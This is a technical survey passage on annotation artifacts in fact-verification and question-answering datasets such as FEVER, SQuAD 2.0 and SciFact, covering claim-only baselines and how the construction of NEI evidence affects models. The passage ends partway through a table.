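The two bigrams are almost equally common, at about 1,270 and 1,130 per million. "Did not" scores nearly seven times higher mostly because it predicts its label much more reliably. A claim containing "worked with" is still more likely to be supported or refuted than NEI.

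| Label | Bigram | LMI in training (millionths) | p(l given w), training | p(l given w), development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuted | did not | 1,478 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Refuted | yet to | 721 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Refuted | failed to | 613 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Supported | united states | 271 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| Supported | least one | 269 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| Supported | person who | 162 | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| NEI | worked with | 221 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
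| NEI | award winning | 98 | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| NEI | wyatt earp | 96 | 0.42 | Does not occur |
| NEI | finished college | 86 | 0.68 | 0.42 |

Refutation cues are by far the strongest. Even the tenth bigram on the refuted list, "not have", has an LMI of 352, higher than that of any bigram for the other two labels. The top ten bigrams have an average p(l | w) of 0.82 for refuted claims and 0.46 for NEI claims.

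NEI cues are also less stable. The NEI share rises from 24.5% in the training set to 33.3% in the development set, so a cue that holds up should have a higher probability in the development column. "Worked with" holds up, with a probability between 1.6 and 1.7 times the class share in both sets. "Finished college" drops from 2.8 times the class share to 1.3 times, a steeper fall than the one in its raw probability, from 0.68 to 0.42. Three of the top ten NEI bigrams are names (Wyatt Earp, Will Ferrell and Tim Rice) that never occur in the development set. A classifier that learned to label claims about Wyatt Earp as NEI would have memorised an accident of sampling. "Award winning", however, is a stronger NEI cue in the development set than in the training set.

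Schuster and colleagues also estimated how many development claims the cues could affect. They took the 1,000 top-ranked bigrams for each label and counted the claims that contain at least one of them. By this measure, 34.3% of refuted claims, 32.8% of supported claims and 16.2% of NEI claims are potentially biased.

The difference probably arises because negated claims share a stock word. In trials, most of FEVER's annotators struggled to negate a claim except by adding "not". NEI claims came from several kinds of alteration, so no single phrase is typical of them. "Award winning" and "finished college" look like details added to make a claim more specific, much as the writers of neutral hypotheses in SNLI added modifiers and motives.

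Schulte, Binau and Derczynski (2020), in *Maintaining Quality in FEVER Annotation*, reached a milder conclusion, calling FEVER "somewhat free" of superficial artifacts. They drew samples with equal numbers of each label and calculated two figures for each cue, meaning a word or bigram. A cue's productivity is the share of claims containing it that have its most common label, and its coverage is the share of all claims that contain it. "Not" has a productivity of 0.86 and "only" has 0.90, but each covers just 4% of claims. Of the 14,320 cues they examined, 12,126 occur with only one label, and none of those covers more than 1% of claims. Comparing labels in pairs, they found fewer artifacts separating supported claims from NEI claims than separating refuted claims from either.

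BERT reaches 61.7% on a dataset with few strong cues, and "not" and "only" explain very little of that accuracy. A classifier that used "not" perfectly and otherwise guessed would gain 0.04 × (0.86 − 0.33), or about two points, over guessing alone, and "only" would add about two more. BERT gained 28 points, so it must have combined many weak cues or used properties that word counts miss, such as how specific a claim is.

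A list of bigrams that shows no obvious bias is therefore weak evidence that a dataset has no claim-only bias. *DialFact* (2021), a dataset of claims made in conversation, cites the heavy overlap of its top bigrams across labels as one sign that it has no obvious lexical biases. The overlap rules out giveaways like "did not", but a trained classifier might still predict the label well from the claim alone.

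Translation does not remove the cues either. In the Czech translation of FEVER from *CsFEVER and CTKFacts* (2022), the words for "is not" and "only" still have productivities of 0.57 and 0.55.

### Later datasets

Some dataset builders responded by trying to keep annotators' habits out of the claims. Aly and colleagues monitored the association between words and verdicts while building FEVEROUS, and Thorne, Glockner and colleagues kept the wording of search questions in AmbiFC. *FAVIQ* (Park, Min and colleagues, 2021) generates claims automatically from search questions. Its A set uses ambiguous questions. For example, a question about when a film was made could refer to its filming in 2000 or its release in 2001, and swapping the two years produces a false claim with no suspicious wording. Its R set makes false claims from a question-answering program's wrong answers.

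The other response was to pair each claim with contrasting pieces of evidence, as *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence* (2021) did in its VitaminC dataset.

| Dataset | Has NEI | Majority (%) | Claim only (%) | With evidence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | Yes | 33.3 | 61.5 | 88.9 |
| FEVER without NEI | No | 50.0 | 79.1 | 92.2 |
| FEVEROUS | Yes | 56 | 58 | |
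| AmbiFC, 2021 version | Yes | 60.5 | 62.2 | 75.0 |
| AmbiFC without neutral | No | 68.6 | 71.7 | |
| FaVIQ, A set | No | 50.0 | 51.3 | 64.9 |
| FaVIQ, R set | No | 50.3 | 59.4 | 74.6 |
| VitaminC, real claims | Yes | 50 | 50 | |

The models differ between rows and, for AmbiFC, between the last two columns, so only large differences in the results are meaningful. The later datasets clearly have less claim-only bias overall than FEVER, but the results provide surprisingly little information about NEI.

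Since NEI makes up only 5% of FEVEROUS, a classifier could achieve the two-point gain over the majority baseline by correctly labelling about a third of the NEI claims and predicting "supported" for all other claims. It could equally do so without ever predicting NEI, by being slightly better than the baseline at identifying refuted claims. FaVIQ has no NEI class.

Claim-only accuracy on VitaminC would be 50% even if the claims were full of cues. Every real claim appears once with supporting evidence and once with refuting or neutral evidence. A claim-only classifier has to give the same answer both times, so it can be right at most half the time. The dataset was designed this way so that a classifier couldn't do well from the claim alone. But claim-only accuracy can't detect whether a claim's wording reveals if its non-supporting evidence is refuting or neutral. A model that recognized that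 the evidence wasn't supportive could use such a cue to choose between the two labels.

AmbiFC gives the most informative result for NEI. Its neutral class is large, and BERT beat the majority baseline by only 1.7 points. This is again partly because each claim is paired with several passages, but the wording also seems fairly free of artifacts. Thorne, Glockner and colleagues measured how evenly the labels are spread over the claims containing a given bigram. The entropy was above 1.5 bits for the most common bigrams, such as "there is", compared with 1.58 for a perfectly even split over three labels. Phrases that strongly favour one label, such as "can get", account for less than 2% of the dataset.

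Claims that people made in the real world also contain cues to their labels. On MultiFC, which collects claims from fact-checking websites, Thorne and Vlachos's RoBERTa scored 46.02% on claims alone and 44.83% when it also saw the accompanying text. On claims from two of those websites, Glockner and colleagues found that a model that saw only the claim did better than one that saw only the evidence, except when the evidence included leaked fact-checks, in which case neither did better. No annotator invented these claims, so their cues can't be traces of an alteration. Thorne and Vlachos attribute them to political viewpoints.

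*X-FACT* (2021), which presents a multilingual dataset of real claims, gave an evidence-reading model random search snippets in the same language as the claim. The model performed about as well as one that saw only the claim. Apparently, it still gave the verdict that the claim's wording suggested, even though the evidence was unrelated. A model that judged whether the evidence was sufficient would have declined to give a verdict, although the dataset's labels would have counted that as an error.

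### Recent tests

More recent work has tested claims alone only occasionally. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) trained classifiers on SciFact's claims without the abstracts, and these classifiers scored well above random guessing and the majority baseline. Classifiers trained on machine-generated claims instead scored close to random on SciFact's development set. This suggests that SciFact's handwritten negations contain cues that the generated ones lack, though the thesis notes that the generated claims may also differ from the originals in other ways.

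The test is harder to interpret with prompted language models, because they haven't been trained on the dataset's labels. *(Fact) Check Your Bias* (2025) had a model judge 500 claims, first without evidence and then with a knowledge base. The model answered "not enough evidence" for 235 claims (47%) in the first run and 12 in the second. The paper describes the first result as a cautious bias. But if the label applies to the claim and its evidence together, "not enough evidence" was the right answer for all 500 claims in the first run, and the model gave a verdict from memory on about half of them. A score from such a run mostly measures what the model remembers and how readily it answers, so it doesn't show whether the claims contain artifacts.

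New benchmarks can also reintroduce the problem on a larger scale. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) combines SciFact with CliniFact, a set of clinical research claims. All 1,025 NEI claims in the combined benchmark come from CliniFact, and all 152 contradicted claims come from SciFact. A classifier that answered NEI for every CliniFact claim and "supported" for every SciFact claim would be right about 65% of the time, against 50.4% for the majority baseline, and its NEI-F1 would be 0.78. A prompted model has no way to learn this rule, but a model fine-tuned on the benchmark might learn it.

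### What a claim-only score proves

As with SNLI, a high score on partial input doesn't prove that a model ignores the rest of the input when it is available. RoBERTa labeled at least 27% of FEVER's claims correctly with the evidence and incorrectly without it. For the claims it got right both times, the scores don't show whether it used the evidence when it had it.

Schuster and colleagues tested whether models actually rely on cues in the claim, using a small test set in which the claim's wording doesn't help predict the label. Models trained on FEVER did much worse on it. But they left NEI out of the test because, they said, such examples are easy to generate. The best-known evidence that FEVER models rely on claim wording therefore covers only the other two labels, where the cues are strongest.

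Some cues may not be artifacts, because some claims are less likely than others to be documented anywhere. Wikipedia usually records where a famous person was born, but it rarely lists everyone that person worked with and almost never lists the people they did not work with. "Worked with" might therefore correlate with NEI in any collection of claims about celebrities, even a carefully assembled one. The same applies to false rumours that nobody has had reason to contradict. By contrast, the link between Wyatt Earp and NEI is hard to explain except by the way FEVER sampled its pages.

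Whether a model should use the real link between claim type and missing evidence depends on what it has to decide. If a search returns nothing about a birthplace, the search has probably failed and is worth repeating, but if it returns nothing about whether two actors worked together, there may be nothing to find. A system that decides whether to keep searching should therefore consider the type of claim. How often similar claims go undocumented doesn't matter when the model has to decide whether a particular set of passages settles the claim. A passage that names both actors in the cast of one film is sufficient, so answering NEI would be wrong even if most "worked with" claims are in fact NEI.

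Claim-only tests withhold the evidence, so they also can't detect cues in it, including any that come from the scripts behind FEVER's NEI examples. This limitation matters more for NEI than for the other labels. Qiu and colleagues therefore kept the mix of claims the same and changed only the kind of evidence that accompanies the NEI examples.

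## Unanswerable questions and what their wording gives away

Much abstention training has used questions instead of claims. In extractive question answering, a model must copy the answer to a question from a given passage, or abstain if the answer isn't there. An unanswerable question is an insufficient-evidence example in another format. Researchers also reuse these questions to train separate detectors. *Towards Reliable and Factual Response Generation* (2024) used SQuAD 2.0, the best-known collection of unanswerable questions, in training a BERT classifier that estimates whether a sentence contains the answer to a question.

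### Written to mislead, or asked in earnest

The first version of the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, SQuAD 1.1, contained only questions that the passage answers. A model could do well by picking the phrase that seemed most related to the question, without checking that it was the answer. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) added 53,775 unanswerable questions to make SQuAD 2.0. Crowd workers wrote up to five for each paragraph of a Wikipedia article. Each question had to mention something in the paragraph, because otherwise a model could spot it by the lack of shared words. The paragraph also had to contain a plausible wrong answer, so that when a question asked for a company, for example, a model couldn't just check whether the paragraph mentioned one. The workers also saw the answerable questions, which encouraged them to write in the same style.

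One paragraph describes several conservation laws and says that the later ones met little opposition. A worker asked which laws faced significant opposition, with "later laws" as the plausible wrong answer. As a claim, "the later laws faced significant opposition" would be labeled refuted rather than NEI. "Unanswerable" therefore covers both refuted and NEI cases, much like the merged "not supported" class in HoVer.

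SQuAD 2.0 was hard for models at first. The usual score is F1, the average word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. On an unanswerable question, abstaining scores 100 and any answer scores 0. The best model in 2018 scored 66.3, people scored 89.5, and a program that always abstained would have scored 48.9. On the development set, the best model scored 67.6. It did much better when a script produced the unanswerable questions, scoring 83.0 when the script paired existing questions with similar paragraphs from the same article and 89.6 when it swapped names, numbers or antonyms. About half of the systems' wrong answers to unanswerable questions exactly matched the plausible answers that workers had marked.

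Two other datasets took questions from people who wanted to know the answer. *Natural Questions* (Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues, 2019) used real Google queries and gave annotators a Wikipedia page from the top five search results. If annotators found no answer on the page, they marked the question as having none. *TyDi QA* (Clark, Choi and colleagues, 2020) collected questions in 11 languages from people who didn't yet know the answers. About half of the training questions in *Natural Questions* and 60% of those in *TyDi QA* are unanswerable, although nobody wrote them to be.

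### What the question alone reveals

The counterpart of a claim-only baseline is a classifier that is given only the question. Asai and Choi (2020), in *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA*, trained a BERT-based one for each dataset. The table shows how accurately it and a strong system that also read the passage or page told answerable from unanswerable questions.

| Dataset | Most common label (%) | Question only (%) | Question and text (%) |
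|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 50.0 | 63.0 | 94.1 |
| Natural Questions | 58.9 | 72.7 | 82.5 |
| TyDi QA | 58.2 | 70.2 | 79.4 |

The wording of SQuAD 2.0's questions reveals about as much about whether they are answerable as the wording of real users' questions does. The gain over always giving the most common label is 13.0 points on SQuAD 2.0, compared with 13.8 and 12.0 on the other two datasets. Asai and Choi instead took the 63% accuracy on SQuAD 2.0 as a sign that crowd workers had successfully imitated answerable questions. That figure may even understate how much the wording reveals. Only a third of SQuAD 2.0's training questions are unanswerable, compared with half of its development questions, so a classifier trained on it will tend to predict "answerable".

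Sen and Saffari (2020), in *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?*, found that 85% of SQuAD 2.0 training questions containing "n't" and 89% of those containing "never" are unanswerable. When they negated every test question, the model trained on SQuAD 2.0 repeated its original answer less than 3% of the time, while models trained on other datasets did so 48% to 94% of the time. This result is consistent with the model understanding negation, but also with it treating words like "never" as a cue to abstain. Negation can explain only part of the 13 points, because it accounts for only 9% of the unanswerable questions that Rajpurkar and colleagues examined.

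The cues in *Natural Questions* are different. Asai and Choi looked at 50 questions that the classifier and the page-reading system both got right. About a third were too vague or weren't really questions, such as a song title followed by the singer's name. Others contained phrases like "which of the following" but gave no options. No passage could answer these, so a model is right to abstain on them from the wording alone. A further 14% asked for lists or superlatives, such as the top ten air defence systems. This cue partly reflects an annotation rule. Annotators had to mark a question unanswerable if its answer was spread over several paragraphs, so the page as a whole might still have been sufficient.

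In a larger sample of unanswerable questions from *Natural Questions*, 38% were ill-formed, and the question-only classifier misclassified only 8.5% of those. It misclassified 33.9% of the ordinary factual questions whose page lacked the answer. These are the closest equivalent of hard NEI, and reading the page reduced the error rate only to 24.1%. When asked who sang "Angel of My Life" and given a page about Billy Joel's song "My Life", the system confidently answered "Billy Joel".

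Adding the text raises accuracy by 31 points on SQuAD 2.0, but by only nine or ten on the other two datasets. Some of that difference comes from the task, since a SQuAD 2.0 model reads one paragraph and a *Natural Questions* model reads a page with 131 paragraphs on average. Some comes from noisy labels, as two annotators of *Natural Questions* agree on answerability only 78.9% of the time. The mismatches that crowd workers create may also be easier to detect once a model can see the passage.

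### A particular kind of mismatch

*A Qualitative Comparison of CoQA, SQuAD 2.0 and QuAC* (Yatskar, 2018) sorts unanswerable questions by what is wrong with them. QuAC is a dataset of conversations in which the questioner can't see the passage.

| Kind of question | Description | SQuAD 2.0 (%) | QuAC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity salad | Combines names from the passage, or invented ones, into nonsense | 21.3 | 5.5 |
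| False premise | Assumes something that the passage contradicts | 21.3 | 0.0 |
| Topic error | Asks about something the passage mentions but doesn't focus on | 13.5 | 16.4 |
| Missing information | Asks for a fact that could plausibly have been in the passage | 16.1 | 71.2 |
| Content negation | Asks for the opposite of something stated | 16.1 | 0.0 |
| Answerable | The label is wrong | 10.9 | 6.8 |

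SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions are more varied, but most simulate a confused reader, and it is hard to imagine anyone asking some of them without having read the passage first. Missing information, the usual reason for abstaining on a sensible question, accounts for only 16%. The sample is small, with 230 questions from SQuAD 2.0 and 73 from QuAC, but the difference between the two datasets is very large.

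The analysis by Rajpurkar and colleagues is fairly consistent with this. In 69% of their sample, the worker had changed a detail so that the question conflicted with the passage, for example by swapping a name or using an antonym. In another 24%, the passage didn't imply an answer. Davis (2021), in *Unanswerable Questions about Images and Texts*, classes all the genuinely unanswerable types as questions with an invalid premise. That seems too strong. One question in the 24% group asks who discovered the plague bacterium, and the related sentence in the passage is about what caused the Black Death. The bacterium did have a discoverer, so the question's premise is valid.

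Adversarial writing removes the crudest giveaways, such as a question unrelated to its passage, but it tends to produce questions that differ from a sentence in the passage by one detail. A model can handle many of these by finding the sentence most like the question and looking for a conflict. Questions from real users are closer to what a deployed system receives, but their labels are noisier, and a model can recognise many of them as unanswerable without reading a passage.

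### Training on SQuAD 2.0 and testing elsewhere

If models learned to judge sufficiency from SQuAD 2.0, they should also abstain correctly on other questions. Early results showed poor transfer between SQuAD 2.0 and QuAC in both directions. A model that Yatskar trained on QuAC scored 25.4 F1 on SQuAD 2.0's development set, where always abstaining would have scored about 50. The same type of model scored 34.3 on QuAC after training on SQuAD 2.0, compared with 60.6 after training on QuAC itself. However, these scores combine finding answers with abstaining, so they don't show which failed to transfer.

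Sulem, Hay and Roth (2021), in *Do We Know What We Don't Know?*, separated two kinds of unanswerable question. Their test pairs single sentences about events with simple questions about when or where something happened. In the "non-competitive" questions, the sentence contains nothing of the type asked for, such as "He was arrested for his crimes" paired with "When was the arrest?" In the "competitive" ones, the sentence contains a tempting wrong answer. For example, one sentence says that a woman went to Mexico after losing her seat in an election, and the question is where the loss took place.

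They trained BERT on SQuAD 2.0, in some cases after training it on MNLI, an entailment dataset with the same three labels as SNLI. All figures are F1 scores, which for unanswerable questions are the percentage on which the model abstained.

| Training | SQuAD 2.0, unanswerable | New test, non-competitive | New test, competitive | New test, answerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 only | 78.40 | 28.46 | 20.80 | 62.39 |
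| Three-label MNLI first | 79.23 | 75.61 | 46.40 | 71.68 |
| Two-label MNLI first | 81.09 | 47.15 | 26.00 | 78.13 |

The model trained only on SQuAD 2.0 answered more than 70% of the questions for which the sentence offered no candidate answer. This may be a side effect of careful dataset design. Rajpurkar and colleagues required a plausible answer in every paragraph, so the model had few chances to learn to abstain when there isn't one.

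Adding MNLI helped a great deal. The two-label version, which used the same sentences but merged "neutral" and "entailment", helped much less on the unanswerable questions, so the separate neutral label seems to matter. MNLI's premises are also single sentences, which may explain part of the gain. The two-label version scored best on SQuAD 2.0 itself, so choosing a model by that score would have meant choosing the one that abstained less reliably elsewhere.

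### Adding a sentence to the passage

Tran, Do and colleagues (2023), in *The Impacts of Unanswerable Questions on the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension*, compared models trained on SQuAD 2.0 with models trained on SQuAD 1.1, which never abstain. They added a distracting sentence to the passages of answerable questions, leaving the correct answer in place. For a question about the body of water to the east, the added sentence named one to the west. The last F1 column gives the scores with abstention disabled.

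| Model | Training data | Original passage | With distractor | With distractor, forced to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | SQuAD 1.1 | 88.4 | 63.8 | |
| BERT | SQuAD 2.0 | 78.4 | 55.2 | 69.6 |
| RoBERTa | SQuAD 1.1 | 91.5 | 70.5 | |
| RoBERTa | SQuAD 2.0 | 84.8 | 58.0 | 75.1 |
| SpanBERT | SQuAD 1.1 | 91.5 | 68.6 | |
| SpanBERT | SQuAD 2.0 | 85.8 | 58.9 | 75.8 |

Models trained on unanswerable questions seem worse than their SQuAD 1.1 counterparts when they can abstain, but they do about five to seven points better when they have to answer. The training was useful in that it made them less likely to accept a distractor sentence as the answer. But on 15% to 21% of all questions, adding the distractor changed a correct answer to "unanswerable". The models apparently detected that the added sentence didn't answer the question and abstained instead of using the sentence that did.

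Tran and colleagues suspected that the models based their decision mainly on the sentence most similar to the question. To test this, they added a sentence to the passage that repeated the question's wording with "not" before an adjective. F1 on answerable questions fell by 57 to 61 points, to between 21 and 29. On 38% to 45% of the questions, the models switched from a correct answer to abstention, and on another 18% to 23% they switched to a wrong answer. The extra sentence would not have affected a model that judged whether the whole passage was sufficient.

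### Later work with language models

These experiments used encoders with at most a few hundred million parameters, and models soon passed human performance on SQuAD 2.0. More recent studies look for a signal of answerability inside larger language models, but transfer to other datasets is still a problem. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) trained linear classifiers on the internal activations of Google's language model Gemma 2. The classifiers reached 85% to 90% accuracy on SQuAD 2.0, but their accuracy on other datasets varied widely, even between classifiers trained on different samples of the same SQuAD questions. Rewording the prompt made little difference, so the problem was the change of dataset.

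Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, got better transfer with a simpler method. They averaged a model's activations over unanswerable questions and subtracted the average over answerable ones to get a direction **v**. A new example with activations **h** has the score **h** · **v** / ‖**v**‖ and counts as unanswerable if that score exceeds a cut-off. On datasets not used in training, the share of unanswerable questions detected fell by an average of 7.4%, compared with 30.2% for a trained classifier.

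That share does not measure over-abstention. A direction in Llama 3 8B's activations and a cut-off, both from SQuAD 2.0, identified 97.9% of the unanswerable questions in MuSiQue, a dataset whose questions require several facts, but also marked 83.6% of the answerable ones as unanswerable. After Lavi and colleagues reset the cut-off using labelled MuSiQue examples, about 77% of each kind were classified correctly. The direction therefore transferred reasonably well but the cut-off did not, and a deployed system may have no labelled examples for resetting it.

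It is also unclear whether the direction represents insufficiency or just a tendency to abstain. When Lavi and colleagues added it to the activations at full strength, the models abstained on 96.8% of unanswerable questions and 95.2% of answerable ones. This shows that the direction controls abstention, but a direction that represented only a general tendency to refuse would have the same effect.

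Some of the apparent errors were labeling mistakes. Lavi and colleagues checked 25 misclassified examples from *Natural Questions* labeled "unanswerable" and judged 11 of the labels wrong. In one example, the question is where the ileum is in the body, and the passage describes it as the last part of the small intestine. The unanswerable examples in the version they used were made by replacing the annotated paragraph with a similar one from the same page, and no one checked that the new paragraph lacked the answer.

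## Predicting the label from the form of the evidence

A model can use surface features of the evidence to predict the label without working out whether the evidence settles the claim. These features include the evidence's length, its position on the source page, and how many words it shares with the claim. Such cues should be strongest for NEI, because datasets usually collect evidence for NEI examples differently from evidence for the other two labels.

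### Words that claim and evidence share

FEVER's annotators wrote claims by altering Wikipedia sentences, so the claims repeat much of the wording of their evidence. Atanasova and colleagues report that claim and evidence share 69% of their tokens (roughly, words) when the claim is supported, 59% when it is refuted and 54% when it is NEI. FEVER records no evidence for NEI claims, so the last figure must describe sentences added to the claims later. Randomly chosen sentences would presumably have shared far fewer words with the claims.

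On these averages, overlap is a better cue for "supported" than for NEI. Average overlap differs by ten points between supported and refuted claims, but by only five between refuted and NEI claims. A refuted claim can also overlap more with its evidence than a supported claim does. For the supported claim "Christa McAuliffe taught social studies", the evidence is that she took a position as a social studies teacher. With the page title, it contains four of the claim's five words. One refuted claim is that Uranium-235 was discovered by Arthur Jeffrey Dempster in 2005. Its evidence gives the year as 1935 but contains the claim's other eight words.

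*DialFact* reports that models tended to label refuted and NEI claims "supported" when the claim and evidence shared many words. In one example, the terms "biathlon" and "cross country skiing" were enough to cause this error in some of the models. This observation comes from reading a few errors, so it doesn't show how often overlap was the cause.

Dataset builders can reduce the cue when they write the claims. *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence* told annotators to avoid copying exact phrases and numbers from the evidence. For instance, if a sentence gives the number of coronavirus cases in a country, the claim might be that the country has more than some other number of cases. The claim then shares the same words with the evidence whether the evidence supports or refutes it.

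Atanasova and colleagues also tested whether trained models depend on overlap. They replaced each test claim's evidence with the evidence of another claim, choosing the one with the most words in common with the test claim, and counted NEI as the correct label every time. BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT (a smaller relative of BERT) chose NEI for 82% to 85% of the FEVER claims and 70% to 81% of the VitaminC claims. Models that relied only on overlap should have done worse.

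That is fairly good evidence against the crudest version of the shortcut, but the test has two weaknesses. Even the best-matching evidence from another claim may share far fewer words with the claim than the claim's own evidence does. And FEVER's annotators wrote several claims from the same source sentence, so the borrowed evidence may sometimes support or refute the claim, in which case the model was right not to answer NEI.

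A second measurement suggests that overlap does have some influence. Atanasova and colleagues deleted parts of the evidence and looked at the cases that models then labelled NEI. On HoVer, claim and evidence shared 61% of their words in these cases, excluding very common words. Training on deliberately incomplete evidence raised the figure to 68%, so the models became more likely to answer NEI when overlap was high. On FEVER the figure rose only from 63% to 65%, and on VitaminC it didn't change.

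### Evidence without the claim

The counterpart of a claim-only baseline is a model that sees only the evidence. *Automatic Fake News Detection* (2021) trained such models on two political fact-checking datasets and found that they most often gave the best results. Much of the predictive signal in the evidence may come from leaked fact-checks, like those Glockner and colleagues found in MultiFC. The experiment was also about whether claims are true, and it doesn't isolate the NEI label.

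A pilot experiment by Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *SURE-RAG*, is more directly about sufficiency. They wanted to train a verifier for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model answers from passages a search tool finds. They gave each claim they took from SciFact several sets of evidence. The full set contained the sentences annotators had marked, and the others had parts removed or replaced. They compared their verifier with simple baselines that each used only one kind of cue, dividing each baseline's macro-F1 (the average F1 score across the three labels) by the verifier's.

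| What the baseline sees | Its macro-F1 divided by the verifier's |
|---|---|
| The claim | 0.92 |
| Length | 1.21 |
| The evidence | 1.29 |
| Word overlap | 1.41 |

A ratio above 1 means that the shortcut beat the verifier, the model meant to judge sufficiency. Counting shared words beat it by 41%. Each claim appeared with both sufficient and insufficient evidence, so the claim's wording should have been little help, yet the claim-only ratio was 0.92. This suggests that the verifier itself was weak. The pilot shows that the cues were present and were stronger in the evidence than in the claim, but it is less useful for measuring their strength because the ratios depend on the verifier. Qiu, Han and Huang kept SciFact only as a cautionary example and built their main benchmark from another dataset.

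The available cue depends on how the insufficient evidence was produced. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (2026) tests one cue on SQuAD 2.0 by counting how many of a question's words occur in the passage. This count separates answerable questions from unrelated ones almost perfectly, with a score of 0.993 out of 1. It scores only 0.573 at separating answerable questions from the unanswerable ones that crowd workers wrote about the same passage. Deleting passages creates a different cue, because a program could label the smaller set insufficient without reading it. To avoid this, the paper takes its deletion examples from NeoQA, a dataset that pairs each question with many evidence sets, ranging from one to 120 passages. The number of passages then predicts sufficiency poorly, with a score of 0.563.

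### The same claims with five kinds of evidence

If each construction leaves its own cue, a model trained on one may fail on another. Qiu and colleagues tested this with their NEI-CAP protocol. They built five versions of SciFact that differ only in the evidence attached to the NEI claims. The construction family of this evidence is the procedure that produced it.

| Evidence | How it is made | Average tokens | Share of the claim's words it contains |
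|---|---|---|---|
| Supported and refuted claims | The dataset's reference evidence | 265 | 0.67 |
| Placeholder | A fixed or empty marker for "no evidence" | 2 | 0.005 |
| Random irrelevant | Text from an unrelated claim or document | 182 | 0.09 |
| Position-biased | Unmarked sentences from a predictable place in a document | 22 | 0.17 |
| BM25 near-miss | A search result that shares many words with the claim but doesn't settle it | 225 | 0.54 |
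| Cited non-rationale | Text from a paper cited for the claim, but not the text that settles it | 212 | 0.43 |

BM25 is a standard search formula that ranks texts by the distinctive words they share with a query. A rationale is the set of sentences an annotator marked as the grounds for a verdict. Qiu and colleagues report the averages for the placeholder and random families directly. The others can be calculated from their averages for whole test sets, because only the NEI evidence changes.

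The first three families are easy to recognise by design. Placeholders and position-biased sentences are less than a tenth as long as the evidence for other claims, so a length rule could pick out most of them. Random passages are too long for such a rule to catch, but they contain only 9% of the claim's words. The last two families are harder to recognise. They are also somewhat shorter than the reference evidence and share fewer words with the claim, but the differences are much smaller.

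Every version of the test set has 76 supported, 40 refuted and 61 NEI examples, so changes in the score can't come from a change in the mix of labels. Qiu and colleagues also split the data by claim, so that a model never sees a test claim during training, even with different evidence. The same scientific paper can appear in both the training and test data, because one paper may be relevant to several claims.

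The hard families need checking, since a search for passages that resemble the claim will sometimes find one that settles it. Two annotators judged 250 candidates without seeing the original labels, the models' predictions or how the evidence was chosen. They found that 223 (89.2%) were truly insufficient, 14 supported the claim and 13 refuted it. So about one in nine labels in an unchecked hard test set is probably wrong, and a perfect judge of sufficiency would appear to miss about that share of the NEI examples.

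The annotators agreed on the main label for 94.4% of the candidates before discussing them. Kappa was lower, at 0.73, because most candidates were NEI and two people would often agree by chance. The annotators classed 195 of the 223 valid examples as hard. The rest were mostly passages on an unrelated topic. Of the 195, 102 were near-misses, 62 shared only a broad topic with the claim, and 31 contained part of what was needed. These counts are rough, since the annotators chose the same subtype only 55% of the time. But they suggest that the set mostly tests whether a model can reject related but unhelpful evidence, and that it has few examples in which the evidence is almost sufficient.

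Of the 195 hard examples, 54 belonged to the held-out test portion, and Qiu and colleagues used these as their most trustworthy test.

### Training on one kind and testing on another

The main models were encoders, which read the claim and evidence together and output one of the three labels. Qiu and colleagues mostly used DeBERTa, a later variant of BERT, and repeated the comparison with RoBERTa and SciBERT, which is pretrained on scientific papers. The table gives NEI-F1.

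| NEI evidence in training | Easy evidence | The two hard families |
|---|---|---|
| Placeholder | 1.000 | 0.000 and 0.000 |
| Random irrelevant | 0.995 | 0.445 and 0.294 |
| None (always answers NEI) | 0.513 | 0.513 and 0.513 |

In the first row, a model trained on placeholders recognised every placeholder and gave no false alarms, but it never answered NEI on either hard family. The zeros held in all five training runs, each from a different random starting point. The same pattern appeared in all three encoders.

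In the training data, NEI appeared only next to a two-token marker, and every real passage came with a definite verdict. A rule that answers NEI when the marker is present and otherwise chooses between "supported" and "refuted" fits that data perfectly, so nothing in training would have pushed the model to learn more.

Random passages look like ordinary evidence on their own, so a model has to compare them with the claim to recognize them. Training on them did transfer a little, but both hard scores are below the 0.513 that a program would get by answering NEI every time. The comparison is slightly unfair, since such a program is useless for the other two labels, but it shows how low a score of 0.445 is. Presumably the model had learned to notice a change of topic, which doesn't help when the evidence is on topic.

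On the 54 checked cases, the placeholder-trained model again had a recall of zero. It labelled 87.0% of them "supported", so it must have labelled the rest "refuted". Only 66% of the test claims with a definite verdict are supported, so the model favoured "supported" more than the mix of labels would justify, perhaps because the passages shared so many words with the claims. A fact-checker using this model would endorse most claims for which it found related but inconclusive evidence.

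Models trained on a mixture of only easy families stayed weak on hard evidence, but training on a balanced mixture of easy and hard families raised recall on the 54 cases to 0.915. With so few cases, sampling error alone could put the true recall anywhere between about 0.81 and 0.96. The test therefore can't rank good models, but it can separate them from a model that never answers NEI.

The 0.915 shows that an encoder can learn to handle near-misses when its training data includes them. It is also not evidence of transfer, because the mixture contained examples of both hard families from which the 54 cases come. The figure alone doesn't show that variety helped, since a mixture can also have more examples than any of its parts. Qiu and colleagues' experiment with the language model Qwen2.5-7B provides better evidence on that point. Every training set had 831 examples, 294 of them NEI, and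 training on mixtures that included hard evidence still worked far better than training on placeholders alone.

### FEVER and HoVer

SciFact is small and its language is technical, so Qiu and colleagues repeated parts of the experiment on two Wikipedia datasets. On a subset of FEVER, they used simple classifiers instead of pretrained encoders. Three of the rows below are for TF-IDF classifiers, which weight each word by how distinctive it is, given both the claim and the evidence. The fourth row is for a classifier given only the evidence, and the last is for one given only measures of length and overlap. The figures are NEI-F1.

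| Classifier | NEI evidence in training | Placeholder | BM25 near-miss | Random irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim and evidence | Placeholder | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Claim and evidence | BM25 near-miss | 0.614 | 0.373 | 0.327 |
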